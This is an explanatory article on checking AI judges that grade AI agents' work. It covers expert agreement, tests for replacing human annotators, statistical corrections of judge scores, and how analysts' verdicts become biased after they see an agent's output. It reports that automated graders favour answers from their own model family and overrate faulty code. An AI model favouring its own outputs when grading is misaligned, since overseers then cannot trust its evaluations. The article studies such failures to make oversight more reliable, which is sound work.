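The experts' alpha of 0.83 and the judge's F1 of 0.81 aren't directly comparable, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't. The paper also gives the judge's weighted recall on source type, 0.79. Each source has exactly one type, so this is the share of sources the judge got right, about 115 of 146. Correcting for chance can only lower that figure, so the judge's corrected agreement must be below 0.79, against 0.83 for the experts. The difference may be due to chance, since the plausible range for the experts' alpha is 0.76 to 0.89. The judge's F1 also drops to 0.75 when all six types count equally, so it was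 weaker on some of the rarer types.

The same conversion supports the neutrality judge. It agreed with the final labels on 86% of answers, and about 62% of the answers were not neutral. If the judge also called about 62% of answers not neutral, chance agreement would be about 53% and kappa about 0.70, close to the experts' 0.72. The judge still had an easier target than the experts, because its verdicts were compared with labels that a third expert had corrected, while each expert's verdicts were compared with another expert's uncorrected ones.

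The experts' agreement on political lean reached an alpha of only 0.65, below Forum AI's own threshold. Under the paper's rule, the team should have revised the rubric before testing the judge. Goldfarb and colleagues report the judge's F1 of 0.79 anyway and say they are still working on the rubric. That score is weak evidence that the judge is good, because the experts found it hard to agree on the labels used to test it.

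### Did the experts' guidance make the difference?

Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their source judge with two judges designed without expert guidance. They gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a short description of the task and example answers with citations. Each agent designed its own rubric and judge, looked at the results and revised its work once. The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code.

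| Agreement with the experts | With expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on whole answers (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge did better on every measure, with a very large difference in spotting bad sources. But the unguided agents were not given the experts' definition of a bad source, which covered any source that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its field. Each agent made up its own scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers then compared with the experts' categories. A human librarian without that definition might also have scored poorly.

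The comparison is good evidence that a judge needs to know what the experts mean by a bad source, but it doesn't show that the long interviews were necessary. To test that, the researchers could give one agent a one-page summary of the definitions and another some labeled examples, then see how much of the gap remains. They plan experiments of this kind. They also claim that repeated prompt engineering does not close the gap, but each unguided agent had only one chance to revise.

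The correlation of 0.37 for whole answers is a problem for using the judge to choose between answers. Goldfarb and colleagues don't explain why it is so much lower than the 0.76 for single sources. One possible reason is that most answers cite a similar mix of sources. If the experts scored most answers between 70 and 85, an average error of 12.8 points would be enough to scramble their order, even if the judge labeled most sources correctly. Averaging the judge's scores over hundreds of answers could still be useful for comparing two AI models, provided its errors don't consistently favor one of them.

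Forum AI has an interest in the result, since it builds the judge being tested and employs all the paper's authors. The paper itself makes the same objection to AI companies, arguing that they "cannot credibly grade their own homework". Forum AI also keeps its test sets private so that AI companies can't tune their models to them, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking the figures.

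### Six rounds of changes to a rubric

Wahi's attempt to calibrate the judge that rated software projects went less well. The judge often scored projects too high on its scale of 1 to 5. One project kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another project contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge had evidently processed the faulty code, so telling it to look more carefully was unlikely to help.

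Wahi changed the judge's instructions five times after the first measurement:

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for projects with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps to verify findings | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
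| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the rubric did not increase exact matches. The last change kept the rubric the same and reversed the order of the score and the reasons in the judge's output. Each piece of text a language model writes depends on what came before, so the reasons can influence the score if the judge writes them first. When it gives the score first, it tends to justify that score in its reasons.

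The sixth round produced five more exact matches than the fifth, but only three more than the original rubric. Wahi's results typically changed by no more than one case between runs, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each version was run only once. Putting reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying even on this evidence.

Wahi also tuned the judge on a subset of 15 projects, where it matched the human scores 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched them 51.9% of the time on all 54 projects. If the judge gave the same ratings in both runs, 12 of its 28 matches came from the subset and 16 from the other 39 projects, a rate of 41%. Reporting only the result on the tuning projects would then have made agreement look about twice as high as it was on the other projects.

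Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but the reference scores may also have contributed. Engineers had apparently scored only these 15 projects, while a model had scored the other 39, so some of the later mismatches could be errors in the model's scores. Engineers would have to score some of those 39 projects to separate the two explanations.

Wahi's result doesn't contradict Forum AI's. The unguided judges lacked the experts' definitions, so adding them could help a lot. Wahi's judge already had a rubric, and rewording it made little difference. The tasks also differ. Whether a website is commercial is a fairly factual question, while choosing between a 3 and a 4 for code quality depends on how heavily a reviewer weighs each fault.

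### Graders for professional work

OpenAI has compared an automated grader with human experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks based on real work in 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals from each task's occupation compared pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also built an automated grader based on GPT-5.

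Each comparison ended in a win, a loss or a tie. Two graders got full credit for agreement if they reached the same verdict, and half credit if only one of them called a tie. By this measure, the automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap is proportionally larger after subtracting chance agreement, since two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The experts were about 21 points above that level and the automated grader about 16, so the automated grader achieved roughly three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

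The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' preference for their own answers. Weak models' work also produced more agreement, both between the grader and the experts and among the experts, because it is easier to tell from a professional's. A judge calibrated on an early version of an agent may therefore be less reliable when the agent improves. OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when it needed internet access. The company still recommends human experts for grading and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

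In the more recent *ELBench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose a judge instead of tuning one, to evaluate AI models that help teachers and students. Three experts independently scored 300 responses, and five language models scored the same responses with the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

The best of the five models, Qwen3.6, reached an average kappa of 0.825, and the worst, Llama-4, reached 0.751. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.856. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the experts about as closely as they agree with one another. As in Forum AI's study, the comparison favors the judge, because the researchers compared its scores with the median of the three experts' scores, which leaves out extreme opinions.

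The researchers also used the same 300 responses to choose the judge and to report its agreement, so the winner's score is probably a little too high. With only five candidates, the inflation should be much smaller than in a search through many versions of a prompt. Qwen3.6 came first on all three types of task. None of the nine models under test belonged to the Qwen family, so the researchers avoided the most obvious form of self-preference.

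### When may a judge take a person's place?

Whether a judge can replace an expert depends on how well people do the same task, so even a kappa of 0.825 may not be enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose that a judge may replace a human annotator if it agrees with the others about as well as that person does. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

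Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label 100 of an agent's reports, and the judge labels them too. The team sets Ana's labels aside and compares both Ana and the judge with Ben and Chloe:

- On 75 reports, Ana and the judge match the other two equally well.
- On 15 reports, Ana matches them better.
- On 10 reports, the judge matches them better.

Ana does at least as well as the judge on 90% of the reports, and the judge does at least as well as Ana on 85%. The judge is therefore 5 points behind. The test allows for this with a margin, ε (epsilon), which represents the time and money that the judge saves. A t-test then checks whether the judge's deficit is reliably smaller than the margin:

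t = (deficit − ε) / standard error

In this example, the standard error is about 5 points. With a margin of 20 points, t is (5 − 20) / 5 = −3, and the judge wins against Ana. With a margin of 10 points, t is −1, which is too close to zero to be statistically significant, so the judge doesn't win. The team repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

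In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with a margin above 30 points, and almost none passed with a margin below 5. They suggest 20 points when the judge would replace experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for casual online workers. Experts cost the most, so replacing them saves the most money, but the larger margin also gives the judge the most leeway where the work is most demanding. They allow other margins if researchers can justify them, for instance by how serious a mistake would be. A security team could reasonably choose a small margin, and should set it before seeing the results.

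The original experiments used six models from 2024 and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on the tenth, which came from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, the study that made AI judges popular. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color but had trouble with questions about shape. A team that uses one judge for several qualities should therefore test the judge on each quality separately, as Melamed and colleagues do when they calibrate.

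These experiments also give mixed support to Wahi's reordering of the judge's output. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made their results worse in 45% of cases. Four labeled examples helped nearly all the models.

### A judge that calls everything harmless

The basic version of the test can fail badly when one label is much more common than the other, which is normal in security work. Suppose three analysts label 100 alerts and all agree that 5 are malicious and 95 are harmless. A judge that calls every alert harmless matches the group as well as any analyst does on 95 alerts and worse on 5. It is 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 2 points, so it passes easily with a margin of 20 points and would still pass with a margin of 10. A security team would need to use the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

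The test also requires each person to label enough cases for a separate t-test. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people label only 10 pairs of texts each, and found that the share of people the judge beat was uninformative. The paper instead reported how often the judge matched the group at least as well as the person it was compared with. That figure is useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding when a judge can replace human labelers.

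*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removes this limit by replacing individual labels instead of whole people. The software repeatedly draws a random sample of cases, takes three human labels for each and calculates alpha. It then swaps one of the three labels for the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if the increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) is reliably below 10%. People don't all have to label the same cases, and about 100 cases are often enough.

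Because alpha corrects for chance, this version rejects a judge that labels every alert harmless. In the example, the three analysts agree perfectly, so their alpha is 1. Replacing one of their labels on every alert with "harmless" lowers alpha to about 0.48, so the judge fails. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that their test led to better decisions than the original, but the paper includes no independent confirmation.

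The researchers tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best form of prompting, the number rose to 95, or 47%. The higher figure is probably optimistic, because each model had up to five chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passed on someone else's data may still fail on a company's own alerts.

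Many security teams have only one analyst whose verdicts they would trust as a reference. Calderon and colleagues suggest that these teams have the expert label a small set of cases, then test whether the AI judge or less experienced analysts match those labels more closely. If the judge matches them more closely, the team has a reason to use it instead of the less experienced analysts, but not instead of the expert.

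Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can rely on a judge's labels once it has passed their test. This is reasonable if the judge replaces a single person grading each report. It is harder to defend if the judge replaces a group of three, because graders in a group often catch one another's mistakes. A judge that misreads one kind of VPN report is likely to misread every report of that kind, and nobody else would be grading them to catch the error.

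## How many expert labels are needed, and how is a judge's score corrected?

An AI judge that isn't accurate enough to replace an expert can still help measure an agent's work. Experts grade a random sample of the cases the judge has graded, and the team uses the differences to estimate and correct the error in the judge's overall score. Even if the judge is far too lenient, the corrected score will be right on average, as long as the sample is random and the experts' verdicts are sound. Any single corrected score can still be off by chance, and how far off depends mainly on the number of expert labels.

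### Working back from the pass rate

In the January example, experts would have accepted 60% of the agent's reports, but a judge with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.95 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.70 passed 69%. The team can read the pass rate p off the dashboard but wants to know θ, the share experts would accept. Collecting the terms that contain θ in the earlier formula for the pass rate gives:

p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

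Subtracting (1 − Sp) from both sides and dividing by (Se + Sp − 1) leaves θ on its own:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For January, it gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65, or 60%.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad reports equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the pass rate, so a one-point error becomes about 1.5 points when J is 0.65 and 5 points when J is 0.2.

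The correction applies to the overall rate and doesn't identify the individual reports that the judge got wrong.

The formula also needs up-to-date error rates. In June the dashboard showed about 75%, but the judge's specificity had fallen to 0.50 and the true share of good reports was 55%. A team that used January's error rates would get a corrected score of 69%. It would report a nine-point rise since January, although the raw score had risen by six points and the agent had become five points worse. The formula gives the right answer with the new specificity, but the team can only learn that value by having experts label some of June's reports.

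### Error rates that are themselves estimates

Even fresh error rates come from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in the result. If the judge grades N reports and the experts' sample contains m₁ good reports and m₀ bad ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately:

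SE = √[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 reports in January and experts label a random 200 of them, about 120 good and 80 bad. The corrected score has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the team estimated from only 80 bad reports. Having the judge grade another 100,000 reports would barely narrow the interval.

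The raw pass rate looks far more precise. With 10,000 verdicts, its 95% interval is 69% plus or minus one point, but the true rate is 60%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

But the team could also have ignored the judge and averaged the 200 expert labels, which would give a standard error of 3.5 points. In this example, adding 10,000 AI verdicts and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction makes the estimate slightly worse.

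Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case of an agent that is right half the time. When both are 90%, the correction helps for agents whose true score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

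They also suggest choosing how many good and bad reports to label. By their rule, the January team should label about 105 bad reports and 95 good ones, which would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points, the same as using the labels alone. The team would have to find the extra bad reports without using the judge's verdicts, because picking reports the judge had rejected would make the judge's specificity look too high.

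### Prediction-powered inference

A different way of combining the same data gets more out of the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it works for AI judges:

estimate = judge's average over all cases + average of (human − judge) over the labeled cases

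Suppose the judge passes 69% of the 10,000 reports. Experts label a random 200 and accept 122 (61%), while the judge passed 142 of the same 200 (71%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 10 points above the experts', so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 reports is 69% − 10 points = 59%.

The standard error has two parts:

SE = √[ variance of the judge's verdicts / number of judged cases + variance of (human − judge) / number of labeled cases ]

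The second part is small when the judge usually agrees with the experts. At January's error rates they disagree on 15% of reports, and the standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone. The 200 labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as about 330 labels alone. At half an hour per case, using the judge saves roughly 65 hours of expert time.

The saving comes from correcting for the luck of the draw. The judge passed 71% of the sample but 69% of all reports, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good ones. The experts' 61% is therefore probably a little high and should come down. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how far it comes down by giving the judge's evidence a weight, λ (lambda):

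estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the sample)

The basic method uses a weight of 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction amounts to a weight of 1/J. The four options can therefore be compared on the same example:

| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error |
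|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 61% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | about 0.7 | 60% | 2.5 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 59% | 2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J, about 1.5 | 58% | 3.7 points |

With the best weight on the judge's scores, the 200 expert labels give an estimate about as precise as 370 would alone. As the judge gets worse, the best weight falls toward zero and the estimate approaches the one from expert labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen weight grows instead, which is why its results become so erratic at low J.

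Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that it still works when the labeled cases contain a different share of good work from the live cases, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Suppose the experts' labels come from an older collection in which only half the reports were good. The judge overstates the quality of that collection by 12.5 points but that of live work by only 9. Prediction-powered inference would subtract too much and give 56.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 60%.

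Neither method can correct the judge's score with old labels once the judge's error rates have changed. With January's labels, Rogan–Gladen gives 69% for June's reports and basic prediction-powered inference gives 66%, but the true figure is 55%. With 200 new labels from June, both would be right on average. The judge would then save less expert work because it has become weaker. Even with the best weight on its scores, the estimate from 200 labels would be only about as precise as one from 270 labels without the judge.

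*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. That could suit a security team whose judge is stricter on login alerts than on cloud alerts.

### Comparing two agents

Teams often use a judge to choose between two agents. One shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates on one agent and reuse them for the other. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and larger models judged the answers.

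On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

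The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake more than twice as large. The same rates couldn't fit both models because Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but didn't bring the estimate much closer to the truth.

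Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning, but the shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On the math questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

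These were small models, and a stronger judge might treat them more evenly. The same problem can still arise between two versions of one agent, as it did between January and June. A team checking whether an update improved its agent should have experts label a sample of the new version's work. If both versions investigate the same alerts, it should also compare their results alert by alert, so that a run of easy cases doesn't favor either one.

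### Choosing the number of labels

A team can plan the number of labels by deciding how precise the result must be. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from n*, the number of labels the team would need without a judge. If the judge grades N cases, the paper's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of expert labels, n:

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For the January judge, ρ² is about 0.47. With 10,000 judged reports, the approximate numbers are:

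| 95% margin of error | Labels without a judge | Labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 90 | 50 |
| ±5 points | 370 | 200 |
| ±3 points | 1,020 | 570 |
| ±2 points | 2,300 | 1,360 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many expert labels, with or without the judge. Having the judge grade more cases soon stops helping, because the number of expert labels, n, can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²). In one of the paper's examples, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. Having the judge grade 2,000 cases reduces the number of expert labels to 65, and grading more could not bring it below 60. The team needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

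Comparing two periods takes more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 labels in January and 200 in June, the margin on the difference would be nearly 8 points, so the team could easily mistake the agent's real five-point decline for noise. Even with nearly 500 labels a month, the team would detect a decline of that size only about half the time.

Estimating how often an agent misses attacks takes even more labels when attacks are rare. If 5% of alerts are malicious, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 attacks. An agent that misses 30% of attacks might miss anywhere from none to six of them. To estimate the miss rate with a standard error of five percentage points, the team would need about 84 attacks, which means labeling nearly 1,700 randomly chosen alerts.

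Experts can label a larger share of the suspicious alerts than of the others if the team weights the results, as in the earlier example of analysts who phoned only some employees. Here the team doesn't have to guess the weights, because it sets each alert's chance of selection in advance.

The team can also send experts more of the cases the judge handles badly, but this usually saves little. In the paper's example, there are two groups of 500 cases, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best split requires 94 labels, while sampling both groups equally would require about 101 by the same formula. The paper instead compares the best split with a poor one that requires 195. Across the paper's examples, the largest saving over equal sampling was 12.9%.

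### A judge no better than the agent

The minimum number of labels depends on ρ², which Dorner and colleagues prove cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the agent it grades. Such a judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. A team that would need 400 labels without the judge would still need at least 200 with it, even if the judge graded a million cases.

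The proof has several conditions:

- The score for each case is a simple right or wrong.
- The experts label a random sample.
- The estimate must be unbiased and use nothing but the two sets of verdicts.
- The judge must agree with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the agent is right.

The last condition holds whenever the judge rejects at least as many good reports as bad ones, which a team can check. Suppose the agent improves until experts would accept 95% of its reports, and the judge keeps its January error rates. Of 10,000 reports, 500 are bad. The judge rejects 350 of those, but it also rejects 475 of the 9,500 good ones. It therefore agrees with the experts on 93.75% of reports, while a judge that passed every report would agree on 95%.

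Under these conditions, even the best weighting makes 200 labels worth only about 270. The same judge made them worth about 370 when the agent was right 60% of the time. So an unchanged judge saves less of the experts' time as the agent improves. The theorem doesn't cover the 60% example, because the judge agreed with the experts on 85% of reports, but even there the labels' value didn't quite double.

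In tests on exam questions and on the chatbot votes from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge more than doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often well below a factor of two. They also cite earlier studies of prediction-powered inference, in which the method rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

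High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose every alert is either malicious or harmless, and a judge gets 80% of them right. Agent A is right on all the alerts the judge got right and on half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. Agent B is right on everything. If the agents are graded against the judge's answers, A scores 90% and B scores 80%, because B disagrees with the judge on every alert the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the agents are right wherever the judge is right and there are only two possible answers.

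This limit is serious for companies that test the newest agents, which may well be better investigators than any available judge. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by more capable models. But the limit is based on the assumption that judging a case is about as hard as solving it, and a team can sometimes make judging easier, for example by giving the judge logs from the week after the alert. According to Dorner and colleagues, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, each expert label could be worth up to four labels used without a judge. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no also helped in their experiments, but each label was still worth less than two when the agent was stronger than the judge.

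A team could use fewer labels by assuming that the judge's old error rates still apply. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased, and this one isn't. The June example shows the risk, which is greatest with a new and more capable agent, because its mistakes may differ from those in the old labels.

### Correcting a voice agent's scores

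Many judges give several scores instead of one verdict, and each score may need its own correction. Singh and colleagues examined this with 242 customer-service conversations, about half from a telecom company's support line and half from a shop. People and two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the agent on the same measures. These are the average scores from the study's main human annotator and from GPT-4.1:

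| Measure | Telecom: human | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Retail: human | Retail: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (fewest turns needed / turns taken) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 2.51 | 1.88 |

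The judge was close to the human on efficiency, too harsh on safety and too generous about recovery from speech errors. Averaging these measures into one score and correcting that would hide errors in opposite directions. Singh and colleagues therefore propose a separate correction for each measure, either a simple multiplier or a straight-line formula:

corrected score = α × judge's score + β

For a yes-or-no measure, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction with α = 1/J and β = −(1 − Sp)/J. Using only a multiplier leaves out β and can give a badly wrong result. In the January example, the right multiplier is 60/69, or 0.87. If the same judge graded an agent whose true score was 30%, it would pass 49.5% of the reports, and the multiplier would turn this into 43% instead of 30%.

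Singh and colleagues don't report fitting these corrections or testing them on new conversations, and their data suggest that a correction from one setting may not suit another. On irreversible actions, GPT-4.1's telecom score must be multiplied by about 5 to match the human score. Multiplying its retail score of 0.51 by the same factor gives about 2.5, but the measure can't exceed 1.

The human scores may also vary too much between annotators to serve as a target. In one telecom configuration, the three annotators reported average recovery times of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns. The multiplier for GPT-4.1 would be about 6 if the first annotator were the reference and about 22 if the second were. Singh and colleagues recommend rewriting the rubric when people disagree this much. The annotators agreed much better on efficiency and on whether the agent had captured details such as order numbers correctly,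 so corrections for those measures have a firmer basis.

They consider straight-line corrections reasonable for retail because human and AI scores correlate strongly across ten measures, at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecom the correlations are only 0.30 and 0.59. But the retail figures depend heavily on the number of recovery turns, the only measure with averages above 1. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. The correlations also show only that measures with high human scores tend to have high AI scores. A correction for safety needs evidence that the judge gives lower safety scores to conversations people consider less safe, but the study compares averages, not individual conversations.

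The telecom safety scores give a reason to doubt this. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the right action is to transfer the call to a person. The judges sometimes gave the agent credit for transferring the call and sometimes penalized it for leaving the task unfinished. A multiplier could raise a judge's average score to the human level without making the judge better at finding the unsafe calls.

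Prediction-powered inference also works with numerical scores, so a company could have people score a random sample of conversations in each setting and correct each measure separately. The corrected averages would be unbiased even for telecom safety. If the judge's scores there are mostly noise, the best weight to give them will be close to zero, and the company will need almost as many human scores as it would without the judge.

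## How is the human reference kept independent once the agent is in use?

Every method of correcting a judge's score needs expert verdicts that the agent didn't influence. These become scarce once analysts work with the agent every day. Suppose the agent has already investigated the São Paulo alert when the analyst opens the ticket. She reads the agent's paragraph about the VPN exit, finds it convincing and clicks "approve". The ticket records a human verdict of "false positive". Six months later, developers add the ticket to the gold set and test the next version of the agent on it. If the sign-in really came from an intruder using the VPN, the new version will be marked correct only if it repeats the old version's mistake.

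When a person approves the verdicts, the evaluation doesn't look like an echo chamber, but it could still be one if she would often have decided differently on her own.

### Analysts who saw a wrong verdict

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 analysts worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email. Bono told them that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of the time.

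The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst got one phishing email marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious".

| Agent's verdict | Analysts correct without the agent | Analysts correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", rightly | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 52% | 46% |
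| "Not malicious", rightly | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, the share of analysts who missed it rose from 17% to 46%. But analysts did much better on harmless emails when they saw a correct verdict from the agent. So a verdict reached with the agent's help can be better for the customer but less useful for testing the agent.

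Suppose an agent misses 20 of 100 phishing emails. At these rates, analysts working alone would flag about 17 of the 20, while analysts who had seen the agent's verdicts would flag about 11. If developers used the second group's verdicts as the answer key, they would count only about 11 of the agent's 20 misses.

Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% represents about 26 people. The assisted group also got the emails marked "malicious" first, so the wrongly cleared one always came among the last 20, when analysts may have been less alert. A third group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts. Its results could separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order, but the paper doesn't give them for the wrongly cleared emails.

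### Does experience protect against it?

Radiologists have taken part in similar experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked a healthy blood vessel as a possible aneurysm.

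The three least experienced readers rated these vessels as certainly healthy in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The three board-certified radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and the three specialists stayed at 19. The AI also helped the least experienced readers find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

Experience gave less protection in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were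 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so these figures don't show what would happen with a real product.

Other evidence suggests that professionals can resist a wrong AI verdict. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first opinion from AI as after one from a person. This is also a reason to hide colleagues' verdicts from anyone who provides blind labels. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor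 accepted a wrong suggestion.

The size of the effect appears to depend on the people, the task and the type of mistake. A company can measure it among its own analysts by planting a few wrong verdicts, as Bono did, in closed cases where they can't harm anyone.

### Agreement rises too

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's score changes when the people who write the answer key have seen its suggestions. They asked online workers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination with any of 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone, and the same GPT-4 tags scored 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

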